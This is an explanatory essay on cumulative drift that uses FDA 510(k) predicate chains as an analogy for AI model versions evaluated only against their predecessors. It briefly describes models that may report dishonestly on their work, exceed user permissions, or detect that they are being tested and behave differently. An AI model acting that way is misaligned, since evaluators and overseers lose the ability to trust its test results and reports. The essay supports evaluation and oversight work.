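# Cumulative drift when each AI model version is compared only with its predecessor

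## Predicate chains in device clearance and versions of AI models

Cumulative drift is the total difference between the current version of an artificial intelligence (AI) model and the last fully assessed version. It can build up unnoticed when a developer compares each new version only with the one before. Suppose evaluators find that version 2 is much like version 1, version 3 is much like version 2, and so on up to version 10. Even if all nine findings are correct, version 10 can be very different from version 1.

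US medical device regulators have used the same kind of chained comparison for about fifty years. Most devices that need review before sale are cleared because they resemble a device already on the market, which may itself have been cleared because it resembled another. The device rules are more explicit than any that AI developers yet follow, which makes the chain easier to understand.

### The 510(k) route

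The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) got its present powers over devices on May 28, 1976, when Congress enacted the Medical Device Amendments, which created three classes of device based on how much control each needs. The U.S. Supreme Court's examples in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) were elastic bandages for Class I, powered wheelchairs for Class II and replacement heart valves for Class III. A new device automatically falls into Class III, which normally requires the most demanding review. A manufacturer can avoid that review by showing "substantial equivalence" to a suitable device already on the market. The manufacturer does this in a submission called a 510(k), after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify FDA at least 90 days before they start selling.

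FDA's guidance document *The 510(k) Program* (2014) describes the current procedure. The manufacturer first picks a predicate, a marketed device with which FDA will compare the new one. The predicate may be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, one that FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that FDA has cleared through a 510(k). The last option makes chains possible. One predicate is enough, and it does not have to be the best device of its kind. FDA cannot dictate the choice, as the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, noted in *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), part of a review that FDA had commissioned.

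Next, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, though "same" allows some variation. *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a 1986 FDA staff memo, discusses dialyzers, which remove excess water from the blood. Older dialyzers were labeled for patients with kidney failure, and some newer ones were labeled for use with a heart-lung machine at the end of surgery. FDA counted this as one intended use. It reached a different conclusion about suction devices, which surgeons had used to clear away blood and bone chips during operations. FDA considered selling a similar device to remove body fat a new use, with new risks such as metabolic changes.

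Reviewers compare the devices' technology last. If the two devices have the same technological characteristics, the new one is substantially equivalent. If they differ, reviewers consider whether the difference raises different questions of safety or effectiveness. If it does not, they consider whether there are acceptable methods for answering the questions and whether the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA gives the example of a knee implant with a new coating, compared with one that has a different coating. The coatings differ chemically, so the implants have different technological characteristics. But for both implants, reviewers need to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the coating affects how the implant fixes to the bone. The new implant can therefore stay on the 510(k) route, and the manufacturer has to supply data on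 the coating.

A device that has a new intended use or raises different questions cannot be cleared by comparison with a predicate. It must go through full premarket approval or, if its risk is low enough, the separate De Novo process for novel devices.

The evidence a submitter needs depends on how much the new device differs from the predicate. For shared features, a description of specifications and materials is usually enough. For differences that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, FDA wants more evidence as the differences grow. The agency also states that it relies in part on its earlier determination about the predicate, so some of the assurance about a cleared device is only as good as what FDA knew about the older one.

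### Premarket approval

For premarket approval, the manufacturer has to show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective using evidence about the device itself, rather than relying on its similarity to an earlier device. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, an application includes laboratory and animal studies on matters such as toxicity, wear and shelf life, as well as clinical investigations with results for every subject, including complications and device failures. The U.S. Supreme Court described premarket approval as "focused on safety, not equivalence".

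Once FDA has approved a device this way, the manufacturer must apply again before making any change that would affect safety or effectiveness. FDA judges the new application by largely the same criteria as the original, so showing that the altered device resembles the old one is not enough.

This takes much more review time. FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval review and 20 hours on each 510(k), according to the court opinion in *Martin v. Medtronic*, which took both figures from a 1996 case. The figures are old, but they give an idea of the gap. In 2005 FDA cleared 3,148 devices through the 510(k) route and granted premarket approval to 32. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put the 510(k) share at 98% of all devices that need review before sale, and defended the comparative method as the right one for most of them. FDA probably could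 not spend 1,200 hours on each of three thousand devices a year, most of which are modest variations on familiar ones.

### A chain of four devices

Surgical mesh shows how far a series of such clearances can run. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, traced the category back to the metal and polymer screens that surgeons used before 1976 to reinforce weak tissue or bone. By 2010, FDA had cleared 547 submissions for surgical mesh, and the products included some of the latest absorbable biomaterials. The four devices below are invented, but they follow an ordinary clearance path.

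| Device | Predicate | Main change | What the clearance established |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on sale in 1974 | None | None | Nothing: A needed no clearance |
| B, cleared in 1984 | A | Finer weave | B is as safe and effective as A |
| C, cleared in 1994 | B | New coating | C is as safe and effective as B |
| D, cleared in 2006 | C | Absorbable material | D is as safe and effective as C |

Device D was cleared by comparison with C, C with B, and B with A, where the predicate chain stops. Nobody had to show that A was safe. The Institute of Medicine reported in *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2011) that individual devices from before 1976 were never systematically assessed for safety and effectiveness. Expert panels classified them by considering the risks of each type of device, without clinically assessing particular products. A 510(k) reviewer may therefore be comparing a new device with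 what the Institute called "some other device whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed".

The chain would have another gap even if A had passed every test, because nobody compared D with A. FDA's rules once tied every device, at least on paper, to the start of its chain. Under the 1986 memo, a manufacturer could submit a comparison with a recently cleared device, but FDA treated this only as evidence that the new device was equivalent to an original predicate, usually one from before 1976. The agency did not routinely require manufacturers to identify those original devices. In 1990 Congress removed even the formal tie by letting manufacturers establish equivalence to any lawfully marketed device instead of one from before 1976.

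Direct comparison with a device from before 1976 has become unusual. FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* confirms that almost all submissions now cite a recently cleared device. Kessler and Phillips object on this basis that critics make too much of the old devices, but a recent predicate shortens only the last link in the chain. In the example, D cites a device twelve years older than itself, and the chain still ends at A.

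A long predicate chain does not necessarily mean that a device is unsafe. FDA can demand clinical data at any link where a change in technology warrants it, so evidence can accumulate as the chain lengthens. The Institute of Medicine also accepted that continued clinical use gives "at least a level of confidence" in the older devices, and it stressed that it was not suggesting that any cleared device was unsafe. It objected that the available information could not support confident conclusions either way. It also found that FDA's data systems were too poor for the agency to trace the decisions behind a current clearance.

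### What a version of an AI model is

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. A version is one set of weights that the developer releases under a name, a number or a date. Some versions come from further training of an earlier version's weights, while others come from a new training run and may share no weights with their predecessor. A model lineage is the series of versions a developer has released, in order of release. It can include versions that share no weights, much as a predicate chain can link devices that have no parts in common.

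Developers now release new versions of AI models every few weeks or months. Training existing weights further is much quicker and cheaper than starting again, so a developer can release an improvement when it is ready instead of saving it for the next large model. Most people use these models over the internet, so the developer can replace one version with another on its own servers. Competition also encourages frequent releases, because a company that waits a year between them falls behind those that do not.

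At that pace it is tempting to test each version lightly. In a light comparison, evaluators run the same tests on the new version and a reference model, usually the previous version, and look for differences. If they find none that matter, they apply the earlier conclusion about risk to the new version. In a full assessment, they work out which harms the model could contribute to, test for each, and decide for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

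The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains a version of this distinction. It is part of a voluntary code that providers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to carry out a full assessment, at a minimum, before they place a model on the market. They identify the large-scale risks, analyze each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and start the assessment again. Between full assessments they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at chosen points, for example on a certain date or after a certain amount of computing power has been used in training. A worrying result can lead to a deeper or a full assessment.

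"Lighter-touch" tests in the code are less thorough, and they need not compare a model with an earlier one. Even a full assessment can inherit some of its content, because signatories need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The code's closest counterpart to substantial equivalence is its category of "similarly safe or safer" models. Providers of such models do not have to publish certain summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that they can claim an exemption from independent outside evaluation.

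### Two ways for a lineage to drift

A lineage can drift because dangerous capabilities rise. Each version may be slightly better than the last at finding flaws in software or explaining how to grow a pathogen. These abilities are usually side effects of general improvements that the developer wants and advertises.

A lineage can also drift because safe behavior weakens. A later version might refuse fewer harmful requests, report less honestly on its own work, or more often exceed the permissions a user has given it. The developer would normally prefer to avoid this loss.

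Capabilities and safe behavior need different tests, because a test built for one will miss changes in the other. Evaluators need to know that the new version is not much more capable than the reference model and that it behaves no less safely. The two also interact. A model that sometimes answers requests for help with a weapon does little harm if its answers are useless, but the same rate of failure becomes serious once the answers are good. Successive versions can therefore become more dangerous even if their refusal rate stays the same.

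Device reviewers mostly need to check whether a new device is worse than its predicate. The 510(k) standard lets manufacturers improve on a predicate freely, and a hernia mesh that does its job better than the last one is not a concern. With AI models, improvements also need to be monitored.

### Why closeness does not carry along a chain

Unlike equality, closeness is not transitive. A can be close to B, and B close to C, without A being close to C. For example, a developer might accept any new version whose refusal rate on harmful requests is within three percentage points of its predecessor's. Successive versions that refuse 98%, 96% and 94% of such requests would all pass, even though the last is four points below the first and would have failed a direct comparison with it.

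By contrast, the relation "at least as safe as" carries along a chain of any length, provided that it is exactly true at every link. If D is at least as safe as C, C as B, and B as A, then D is at least as safe as A. The legal test for devices has this property if read literally. In practice, however, testing cannot reliably distinguish a very small loss of safety from no loss, and "the same intended use" can be read broadly enough to cover uses as different as those in a kidney ward and a heart-lung machine. Reviewers also concentrate on whatever changed at the latest step, so they may never consider a problem that arises only from the combination of an old change and a new one.

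Drift is not inevitable, because differences can cancel out and each version can be a real improvement on the last. But comparing only neighboring versions can't establish whether drift has occurred. That requires a direct comparison between the current version and the last one that had a full assessment. No such comparison is possible for the mesh in the example, because the chain contains no fully assessed device. An AI developer can make the comparison if it assessed some earlier version in full and has kept both the model and the results.

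## What the record of medical devices shows

Some chains of FDA clearances have drifted a long way. In 2008 the agency cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which compares gene activity in a tumor with the patterns of 15 common tumors to help doctors work out where the cancer started. Its predicate was 2005 software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders from blood tests, and that software's predicate was a 1995 kit that tests for illicit drugs. The three products share little except a computer program that compares a sample with a database. *Left to Their Own Devices* (2010), a critique of FDA's review methods, cites this chain as an example of "predicate creep", another name for cumulative drift.

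The cancer test may still be good. A device can differ from its ancestors because it is better or because it has a different use. So it is fairly easy to show that predicate chains drift, but much harder to show that the drift has hurt anyone.

### The ASR hip

In a total hip replacement, the surgeon fixes a cup into the pelvis and a stem into the thigh bone, and a ball on top of the stem turns inside the cup. In DePuy's ASR XL, both the ball and the cup were metal. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study, and DePuy recalled it worldwide about two years later.

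Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA's database and its freedom of information office to trace the earlier devices behind the implant's clearance. They found 95, going back more than five decades. These included 52 parts for the cup side of the joint, 15 balls or sleeves that join a ball to a stem, and some stems.

DePuy presented the ASR XL as an extension of a product line that FDA had already cleared. The main change was larger balls, which measured 57 to 63 millimeters across, according to the clearance record republished by Innolitics. An earlier ASR clearance covered balls of 39 to 55 millimeters. DePuy listed several predicates for different parts of the design, including earlier ASR cups, the larger sizes of a metal hip made by its competitor Wright Medical, some adapter sleeves, and the Corail stem.

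The case for equivalence relied on the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball. Each resembled a feature of a predicate, but no earlier device had combined all three, as RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported in *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate". A reviewer who compares each feature with a different older device can recognize every feature but still know very little about how they work together.

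The chain ended at three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who had them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. The three hips and their descendants could still serve as predicates, because a device loses that status only if FDA removes it from the market or a court finds it adulterated or misbranded, not if its manufacturer withdraws it. FDA has estimated that 29% of cleared devices never reached the market or are no longer sold, and the Institute of Medicine pointed out that all of them may serve as predicates.

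In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were having to revise the ASR XL (operate again to repair or replace it) at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the revision rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and everywhere else in 2010. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg said that failure can cause pain, release chromium into the blood, and lead to repeat operations that leave some patients needing a wheelchair.

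The evidence only partly supports reading this as 95 small steps that ended in a disaster. A five-year revision rate published in 2010 has to come from hips that surgeons implanted in about 2005 or earlier. Those patients got their implants abroad, before the 2008 clearance, so the 13% figure is weak evidence about the change DePuy made in the last step. The design was probably already failing when DePuy cited its own earlier ASR cups as predicates.

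The oldest devices in the chain also fit the drift explanation poorly. If they were bad hips, the chain may have preserved a fault rather than drifted away from a safe design. The ASR XL might well have passed even a direct comparison with the McKee-Farrar, which would have spanned the whole chain, because the standard was so low. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have caught the problem. In the Australian registry, the gap between the ASR and conventional hips was visible after nine months.

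### Transvaginal mesh

Surgeons use mesh to support pelvic organs that sag, a condition called prolapse, and they insert some of these meshes through the vagina. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) built a family tree of the devices by searching FDA's records forward from the early clearances of two devices. Surgeons had used the first, Mersilene Mesh, for hernias since 1954, and FDA cleared it in 1985. FDA cleared the second, the ProteGen Sling, in 1996, and it was later withdrawn from the market.

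The tree contained 61 devices, and Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence in the submissions for any of them. For devices that researchers later tested in randomized trials, the first results came out a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after. By 2011 the FDA was warning of serious complications, including infections, perforated organs and mesh that wore through the vaginal wall.

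In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study the safety of their meshes. Of 119 orders, 79 ended with the manufacturer taking the product off the market and 26 with it dropping the use in question from the label. By March 2017 only seven studies were under way, and none had reported results. For most of these products, nobody will know how the benefits compared with the harms. The agency moved the whole category into Class III in January 2016, twenty years after ProteGen.

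The chain here began with Mersilene, whose long clinical record had little relevance to the pelvic floor, where the later devices were used. Mersilene had not been tested there when ProteGen cited it, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, a review of the surgery. In 1999 FDA asked mesh makers for data on tensile and burst strength, but not for fatigue tests, which would have shown how the material withstood repeated strain.

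Mesh is a better example of drift than the hip, but most of the change seems to have come in one step, the move from hernias to the pelvic floor. A reviewer could have questioned that step without knowing anything about the rest of the chain. A 1998 tape for treating urinary incontinence also descends from ProteGen, but Heneghan and colleagues accept that slings of this kind appear to be safe and effective.

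### Maps of the predicate network

In *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, Robles (2021) used an algorithm to extract predicates from tens of thousands of FDA documents. He started with the 532 orthopedic devices that FDA cleared in 2020 and identified their predicates, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on.

| Links back from 2020 | Predicates, counting repeats | Different devices | Share of the 532 devices with complete records this far back |
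|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 1,800 | Over 1,400 | 99% |
| 2 | Over 6,100 | Over 2,700 | 79% |
| 3 | Over 17,000 | Over 3,400 | 34% |
| 4 | Not counted | Not counted | 9% |

The totals grow so fast because most devices cite several predicates. Removing repeats shrinks the totals, since many chains include the same older devices. A fault in one shared device could affect many current products.

The ASR XL's count of 95 ancestors exaggerates how many times a small change could have been added to the last one, because drift builds up over generations and one generation can include several ancestors. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) covers 77 meshes that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors, and one had 165, but the ancestors spanned only about seven generations on average.

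Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, tried to measure how much devices had changed, which a count of links can't show, by comparing the wording of FDA summaries. A score of 1 means two descriptions match, and 0 means they have nothing in common. For 2,721 devices cleared in 2020 and their ancestors, the average similarity between a device and its immediate predicate had not changed much since 2003. Pai took this as a sign that the standard for equivalence had held steady. That may be true, but even under a steady standard, small differences between each device and its predicate can add up to a large change along the chain.

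Pai also traced a small family of devices that give patients nitric oxide gas. Every product of this type on the market descended from one that had been recalled for design flaws. One of its early descendants had 11 direct descendants, whose similarity scores against it ranged from 0.83 down to 0.08. The low scores suggest that a device can differ greatly even from its direct predecessor. But the scores are rough evidence, because the descriptions are only 50 to 100 words each and two writers can describe the same machine differently.

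Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) instead used the codes and classes that FDA assigns to types of device. They tested this method on the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found signs of predicate creep. Their method can flag a chain for closer inspection, but a change of category does not show that a product has become less safe.

AI medical devices now have their own chains of predicates. FDA cleared 155 of these devices through the 510(k) route in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. They had 141 different main predicates, 91 with AI and 50 without. When the predicate has no AI, the comparison can show that the new product does the same job about as well, but experience with the older product doesn't show how a trained model fails.

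Of the 141 predicates, four had come through the De Novo process and the other 137 had 510(k) clearances, so nearly every AI device cleared that year was at least two links away from a device of its kind that had been assessed from scratch. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices, half of those 43 within about 1.2 years of authorization. Many of the 903 were recent, so the share recalled will probably rise.

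### Do recalled predicates lead to recalled devices?

FDA reserves Class I recalls for faults that are likely to cause serious harm or death. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, identified 156 devices from the 510(k) route with such recalls between 2017 and 2021. They found the predicates of 127, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

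That percentage is hard to interpret without a comparison, so they also matched the recalled predicates with similar ones that had no Class I recall, and followed the devices that cited each group. Devices that descended from a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as those that descended from a matched predicate (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) used a much larger sample and also counted less serious recalls. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of the 35,176 devices in the sample, which FDA had cleared between 2003 and 2018. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. Fewer than 1% of devices cited such predicates,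 and the interval around the estimate was wide, from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

Everhart and colleagues also found that recalls were slightly more common among devices with more predicates, with each increase of one standard deviation in the number cited associated with a rise of 1.25 points. An earlier FDA analysis, *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates*, covered 18,332 submissions from 2005 to 2009. Those with more than five predicates averaged 5.35 reports of deaths, injuries or malfunctions each, compared with about 1.8 for the rest. But when FDA checked the data, it found that three devices accounted for much of the gap, its systems could not count predicates reliably, and staff could not match most of the reports to a particular submission. FDA concluded that citing many predicates did not seem to be a risk factor in its own right.

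The later study had better data and twice as many devices, so a small association is probably real. The predicates may not be the cause, because complicated devices tend to have more predicates and also have more parts that can fail.

Contrary to a common criticism of the 510(k) route, devices were less likely to be recalled when their newest predicate was older. Each additional standard deviation of predicate age was associated with a recall probability 0.78 percentage points lower. The reason may be that an older predicate's faults have had time to emerge, whereas few people have used a product released last year. If so, chains in which new versions follow each other very quickly are riskier than slow ones.

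Recalls are also an uneven measure of harm because they depend on somebody noticing the fault and on how the agency grades it. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (UNI FEMORAL)* (2011) lists the recall of the ASR XL's metal balls as Class II, so a count of Class I recalls would leave out that failure. Recall rates also vary widely by type of device. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) reports a recall rate of 6.2% for 3,194 plastic surgery devices, about half the rate for other 510(k) devices. Within the specialty, the rate was three times as high for implants and fixation devices as for lasers and similar equipment.

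### Drift, a bad step or a bad ancestor

When a device based on a long line of earlier devices fails, drift is only one possible cause. An earlier device may have been unsafe and later designs copied the fault, or a reviewer may have accepted a change that should have required a trial. Drift is the cause only if each change was reasonable compared with the previous device and the harm came from the combined changes.

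The recall studies cannot distinguish between these. Kadakia and colleagues provide good evidence about faulty ancestors, since a recalled predicate has a known fault. But the predicate and its descendant often come from the same manufacturer or belong to the same problem-prone type of device, and matching removes only part of that effect. The number of predicates measures how many older devices a submission draws on at one link, and the age of the newest predicate measures the time between two neighbors. None of them measures the distance between a device and its last ancestor with solid clinical evidence.

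To isolate drift, a researcher would need to know that distance for many devices, then test whether recalls rise with it among devices whose individual links were all equally short. FDA's records are too incomplete for this. Robles could trace only 9% of recent orthopedic devices completely through four links, and the Institute of Medicine found that the agency's own staff are not much better equipped to do so.

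The case histories contain no clean example of harm from drift alone. The harm from the ASR hip seems to have come mostly from a faulty ancestor combined with an untested mix of features, and the harm from mesh mostly from one bad step in the chain. The Pathwork test is a clear case of drift, but it caused no known harm. Harm from drift alone may be rare, or nobody may be keeping the records that would reveal it. The device record does establish that chained comparison lets products become very different from anything that was tested properly, and that faults pass down the chain.

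### The Institute of Medicine and Shapiro

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process could not become a real evaluation of safety while the test remained similarity to any previously cleared device, and it wanted the process replaced. It also worried about device "creep", in which a product on sale can move away from the version that FDA cleared through changes too small to need a new 510(k). Manufacturers largely decide for themselves when a modification is big enough to need one, and they do not have to report every minor change or series of minor changes.

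Shapiro, a lawyer who specializes in FDA regulation, thinks the Institute attacked a process that no longer exists. He says the committee relied on the law as it stood before 1990. Since then, submissions have grown from short descriptions to test data that can run to thousands of pages. He dismisses as "mythical" the often-quoted figure of 20 hours per review, which comes from 1987 testimony. FDA, too, maintains that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision. But by FDA's own figures, its main device office asks for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

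Shapiro regards the chain as a strength. He compares it to common law, in which judges build on earlier rulings and old cases gradually fall out of use. In a sample of 200 clearances, the median predicate was 53 months old. He argues that reviewers can concentrate on what has changed because the safety of most moderate-risk devices can be divided into separate questions, such as whether a material irritates tissue, whether the electrics are safe and whether a part is sterile.

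The most important point in the dispute is whether the parts of a device interact. If they are independent, checking each change as it comes works well, and a long chain of checks is not much worse than a short one. If they interact, each check can be sound and still miss a problem the interaction causes. A blood pressure cuff is close to the independent case, and a metal hip with a new combination of surface and size is closer to the interacting one.

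Shapiro does not think the metal hips count against the 510(k) route. Congress had meant such high-risk devices to go through premarket approval, and FDA was letting them use the 510(k) route only until it finished classifying them, which it still had not done after more than 35 years. This is a fair defense of the route for moderate-risk products, but it is less reassuring about chained comparison as a method, because Shapiro concedes that high-risk products should not rely on it. The defense also does not cover mesh, which was in Class II all along. Shapiro cites FDA's plan to reclassify mesh as proof that the system can correct itself, but that correction came after two decades of use.

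Shapiro's argument about recall statistics is stronger. An earlier study of 113 Class I recalls found that 71% involved 510(k) devices and 19% involved devices with premarket approval. It concluded that premarket approval was safer. Shapiro replied that 71% is well below the 510(k) route's 98% share of reviewed devices. Later data support his arithmetic. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, found that the probability of a recall within nine years was 32.0% for devices with premarket approval and 12.6% for 510(k) devices. For Class I recalls, it was 5.8% and 0.9%, respectively.

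These figures don't show that the lighter review is safer, because devices go through premarket approval when their failure would be dangerous, and makers have more reason to recall a heart valve than a bandage. But they are a reason not to treat a full assessment as a guarantee. Mooghali and colleagues studied 193 devices with premarket approval and found that most features of the devices and their trials did not predict which would later be recalled, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. They wanted better monitoring after sale.

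### Where devices and AI models differ

Shapiro's argument about separate parts is hard to apply to an AI model. An engineer can point to the coating that changed on a knee implant, but a developer that trains a model further may alter millions or billions of weights at once. The same weights are involved in writing code, giving medical advice and refusing dangerous requests, so training meant to improve one of these can affect the others. Evaluators usually have no unchanged part that they can safely leave out of the tests.

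A general-purpose model also lacks a narrow intended use. FDA can ask whether a mesh is for hernias or prolapse and treat these as different uses. People use one model for thousands of tasks, including some its developer never thought of, so a new version can acquire a new use without any change to its label.

AI lineages also turn over much faster than device lineages. At the median predicate age in Shapiro's sample, seven generations of devices would take about 31 years. A developer that releases a version every two months would produce seven in 14 months. The Australian registry needed about nine months of data to expose the problem with the ASR hip. In that time, such an AI developer might replace a version four times, so harm from that version may become clear only when its descendants are already in use.

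Some of the differences favor AI. Surgeons have to operate on a patient to remove a recalled hip implant, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. It can't do this if it has published the weights, because other people will have copies. Records should be better too. A predicate chain often passes through several companies, each with its own trade secrets, and some of them have closed. A model lineage normally belongs to one developer, which knows what it released and when, and can keep every test result.

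AI developers' biggest advantage over device makers is that an old model does not wear out, so it can still be tested. Nobody could ethically implant a McKee-Farrar hip today to compare it with the ASR XL, and the comparison would take years. If an AI developer has kept an old model's weights and the software needed to run it, evaluators can give that model and the newest one the same tests in the same week, including tests that did not exist when the old model came out. Running a model costs very little compared with training it. The developer can therefore measure cumulative drift directly, at least on whatever the tests cover. However, a model, unlike a device, may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently, and a newer model may be better at this than an older one. Two models with the same score could then behave quite differently in ordinary use.

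## How small accepted changes add up

How far a series of model versions can drift depends on how much worse each version may be than the last and whether the changes are in the same direction. Suppose a developer measures the share of harmful prompts that a model handles safely, and accepts any new version that scores no more than d percentage points below its predecessor. The limit d is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that still counts as "no worse".

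If each version can score up to d points below its predecessor, n versions can lose up to n × d points in total. With a margin of one point, ten versions can lose ten points, and with a margin of three points they can lose thirty. The rule sets no limit on the total, because the developer can always release another version. If the margin is a share of the predecessor's score, the losses compound. For example, if each version keeps 97% of the previous score, the tenth keeps 74% of the original.

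That is the worst case, and it happens only if every version uses up the whole margin. If the changes are instead random, independent and as likely to be gains as losses, the gains cancel some of the losses. When each change has a standard deviation of s, the variances add up to n × s² after n versions, so the typical drift is s × √n in either direction. If s is one point, that is about 3.2 points after ten versions and 10 points after a hundred.

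Real lineages probably combine a steady loss with random variation. If each version loses m points on average, with a standard deviation of s, then after n versions the expected loss is n × m and the scatter around it is s × √n. The expected loss exceeds the scatter once n is greater than (s/m)². If the average loss is 0.2 points, which is too small to detect in a single version, and the standard deviation is one point, that takes 25 versions, or about two years of monthly releases.

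Both formulas leave out some things that matter in practice. A developer who notices a low score will usually try to raise it in the next version, which counteracts the drift. A score that starts near 100% also has much more room to fall than to rise.

### Selection gives the steps a direction

Developers train several candidates and release the one that users prefer or that does best at tasks such as coding. This choice has no average effect on safety if usefulness and safe behavior are unrelated among the candidates, but if they conflict even slightly, the most useful candidate will tend to be less safe than average.

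Suppose a developer picks the most useful of ten candidates, their safety scores have a standard deviation of one point, and the correlation between usefulness and safety is −0.3. If both follow normal distributions, the most useful candidate is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for usefulness, so its expected safety score is 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 points below the mean. If each new set of candidates centers on the last release, ten rounds lower the expected safety score by 4.6 points, more than the 3.2 points of typical random drift, even though the developer never set out to choose a less safe model. Testing the candidates for safety first reduces the effect, but some that have become less safe will pass by luck.

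Such a conflict is likely to arise over refusals, because users dislike a model that refuses too much. A system card is a developer's report on safety and capability tests of a released model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes an update to the everyday ChatGPT model that cut unnecessary dead ends and caveats. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* also reports fewer refusals and some trade-offs on safety. In OpenAI's tests, the share of safe responses fell from 92.6% to 86.6% for sexual content and from 92.3% to 89.5% for self-harm. Selection for usefulness would produce such declines, but an update changes many things at once, and the score for nonviolent illicit behavior rose from 83.2% to 92.1%.

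Further training on entirely benign data can weaken a model's safety training, according to earlier work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### Ten losses of one point

Suppose a model handles 95% of harmful prompts safely and each of the next ten versions loses one percentage point, so the last handles 85%. At each release, evaluators give the old and new versions 1,000 fresh prompts each. They run a two-sided test at the 5% level, so they report a difference only if two identical models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

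The standard error of such a comparison is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/1,000 + p₂(1 − p₂)/1,000), where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' rates of safe handling. For rates of 95% and 94%, it is 1.02 points. The test flags a drop when the measured loss is more than 1.96 standard errors, or 2.0 points. A true loss of one point produces a measured loss that large about 16% of the time. Results vary more as the rates move away from 100%, so later drops of the same size are harder to detect.

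| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Measured loss needed for a flag (points) | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% with 94% | 1.02 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 90% with 89% | 1.37 | 2.7 | 11% |
| 86% with 85% | 1.57 | 3.1 | 9% |
| 95% with 85% | 1.32 | 2.6 | Over 99.99% |

The evaluators have about a 28% chance of missing all ten drops, which is the product of the ten chances of a miss, from 0.84 for the first drop to 0.91 for the last. After the ten drops, the rate of unsafe answers has tripled, from 5% to 15%. The calculation assumes that both versions get new prompts for every comparison. If the evaluators instead test each version once and use its score in both of its comparisons, the chance falls to roughly 25%, because a lucky score that hides one drop makes the next drop look bigger.

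In the other 72% of cases, the evaluators see at least one flag, but they could easily dismiss it because even an unchanged lineage would get at least one false flag for a drop 22% of the time. Across all cases, the tests flag an average of only 1.2 of the ten drops. A developer who repairs one flagged drop recovers only one of the ten points lost.

Testing the first version directly against the last requires no extra prompts. The difference is ten points and the standard error is 1.32, so the z-score (the number of standard errors between the result and zero) is about 7.6. Two identical models would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion tests.

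Much larger tests of neighboring versions would also help. To catch a one-point drop 80% of the time, evaluators would need about 8,200 prompts per model when comparing the first two versions and 19,500 when comparing the last two.

Giving both versions the same prompts reduces noise without requiring more prompts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the noise then depends only on how often the two models' results differ. When each model gets about half the questions right and their results differ on a tenth of them, treating the two sets of results as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In the ten-version example, if neighboring versions' results differed on 5% of prompts, using the same prompts would raise the chance of catching the first drop from 16% to only 29%.

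### "No significant difference" does not mean "the same"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls a new model "comparable" to its predecessor when their scores are "not statistically significantly different". *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update, defines the word the same way. But a difference test assumes that the models are the same and looks for evidence against that. If it finds none, the models may be the same, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that a non-significant result cannot establish that there is no effect.

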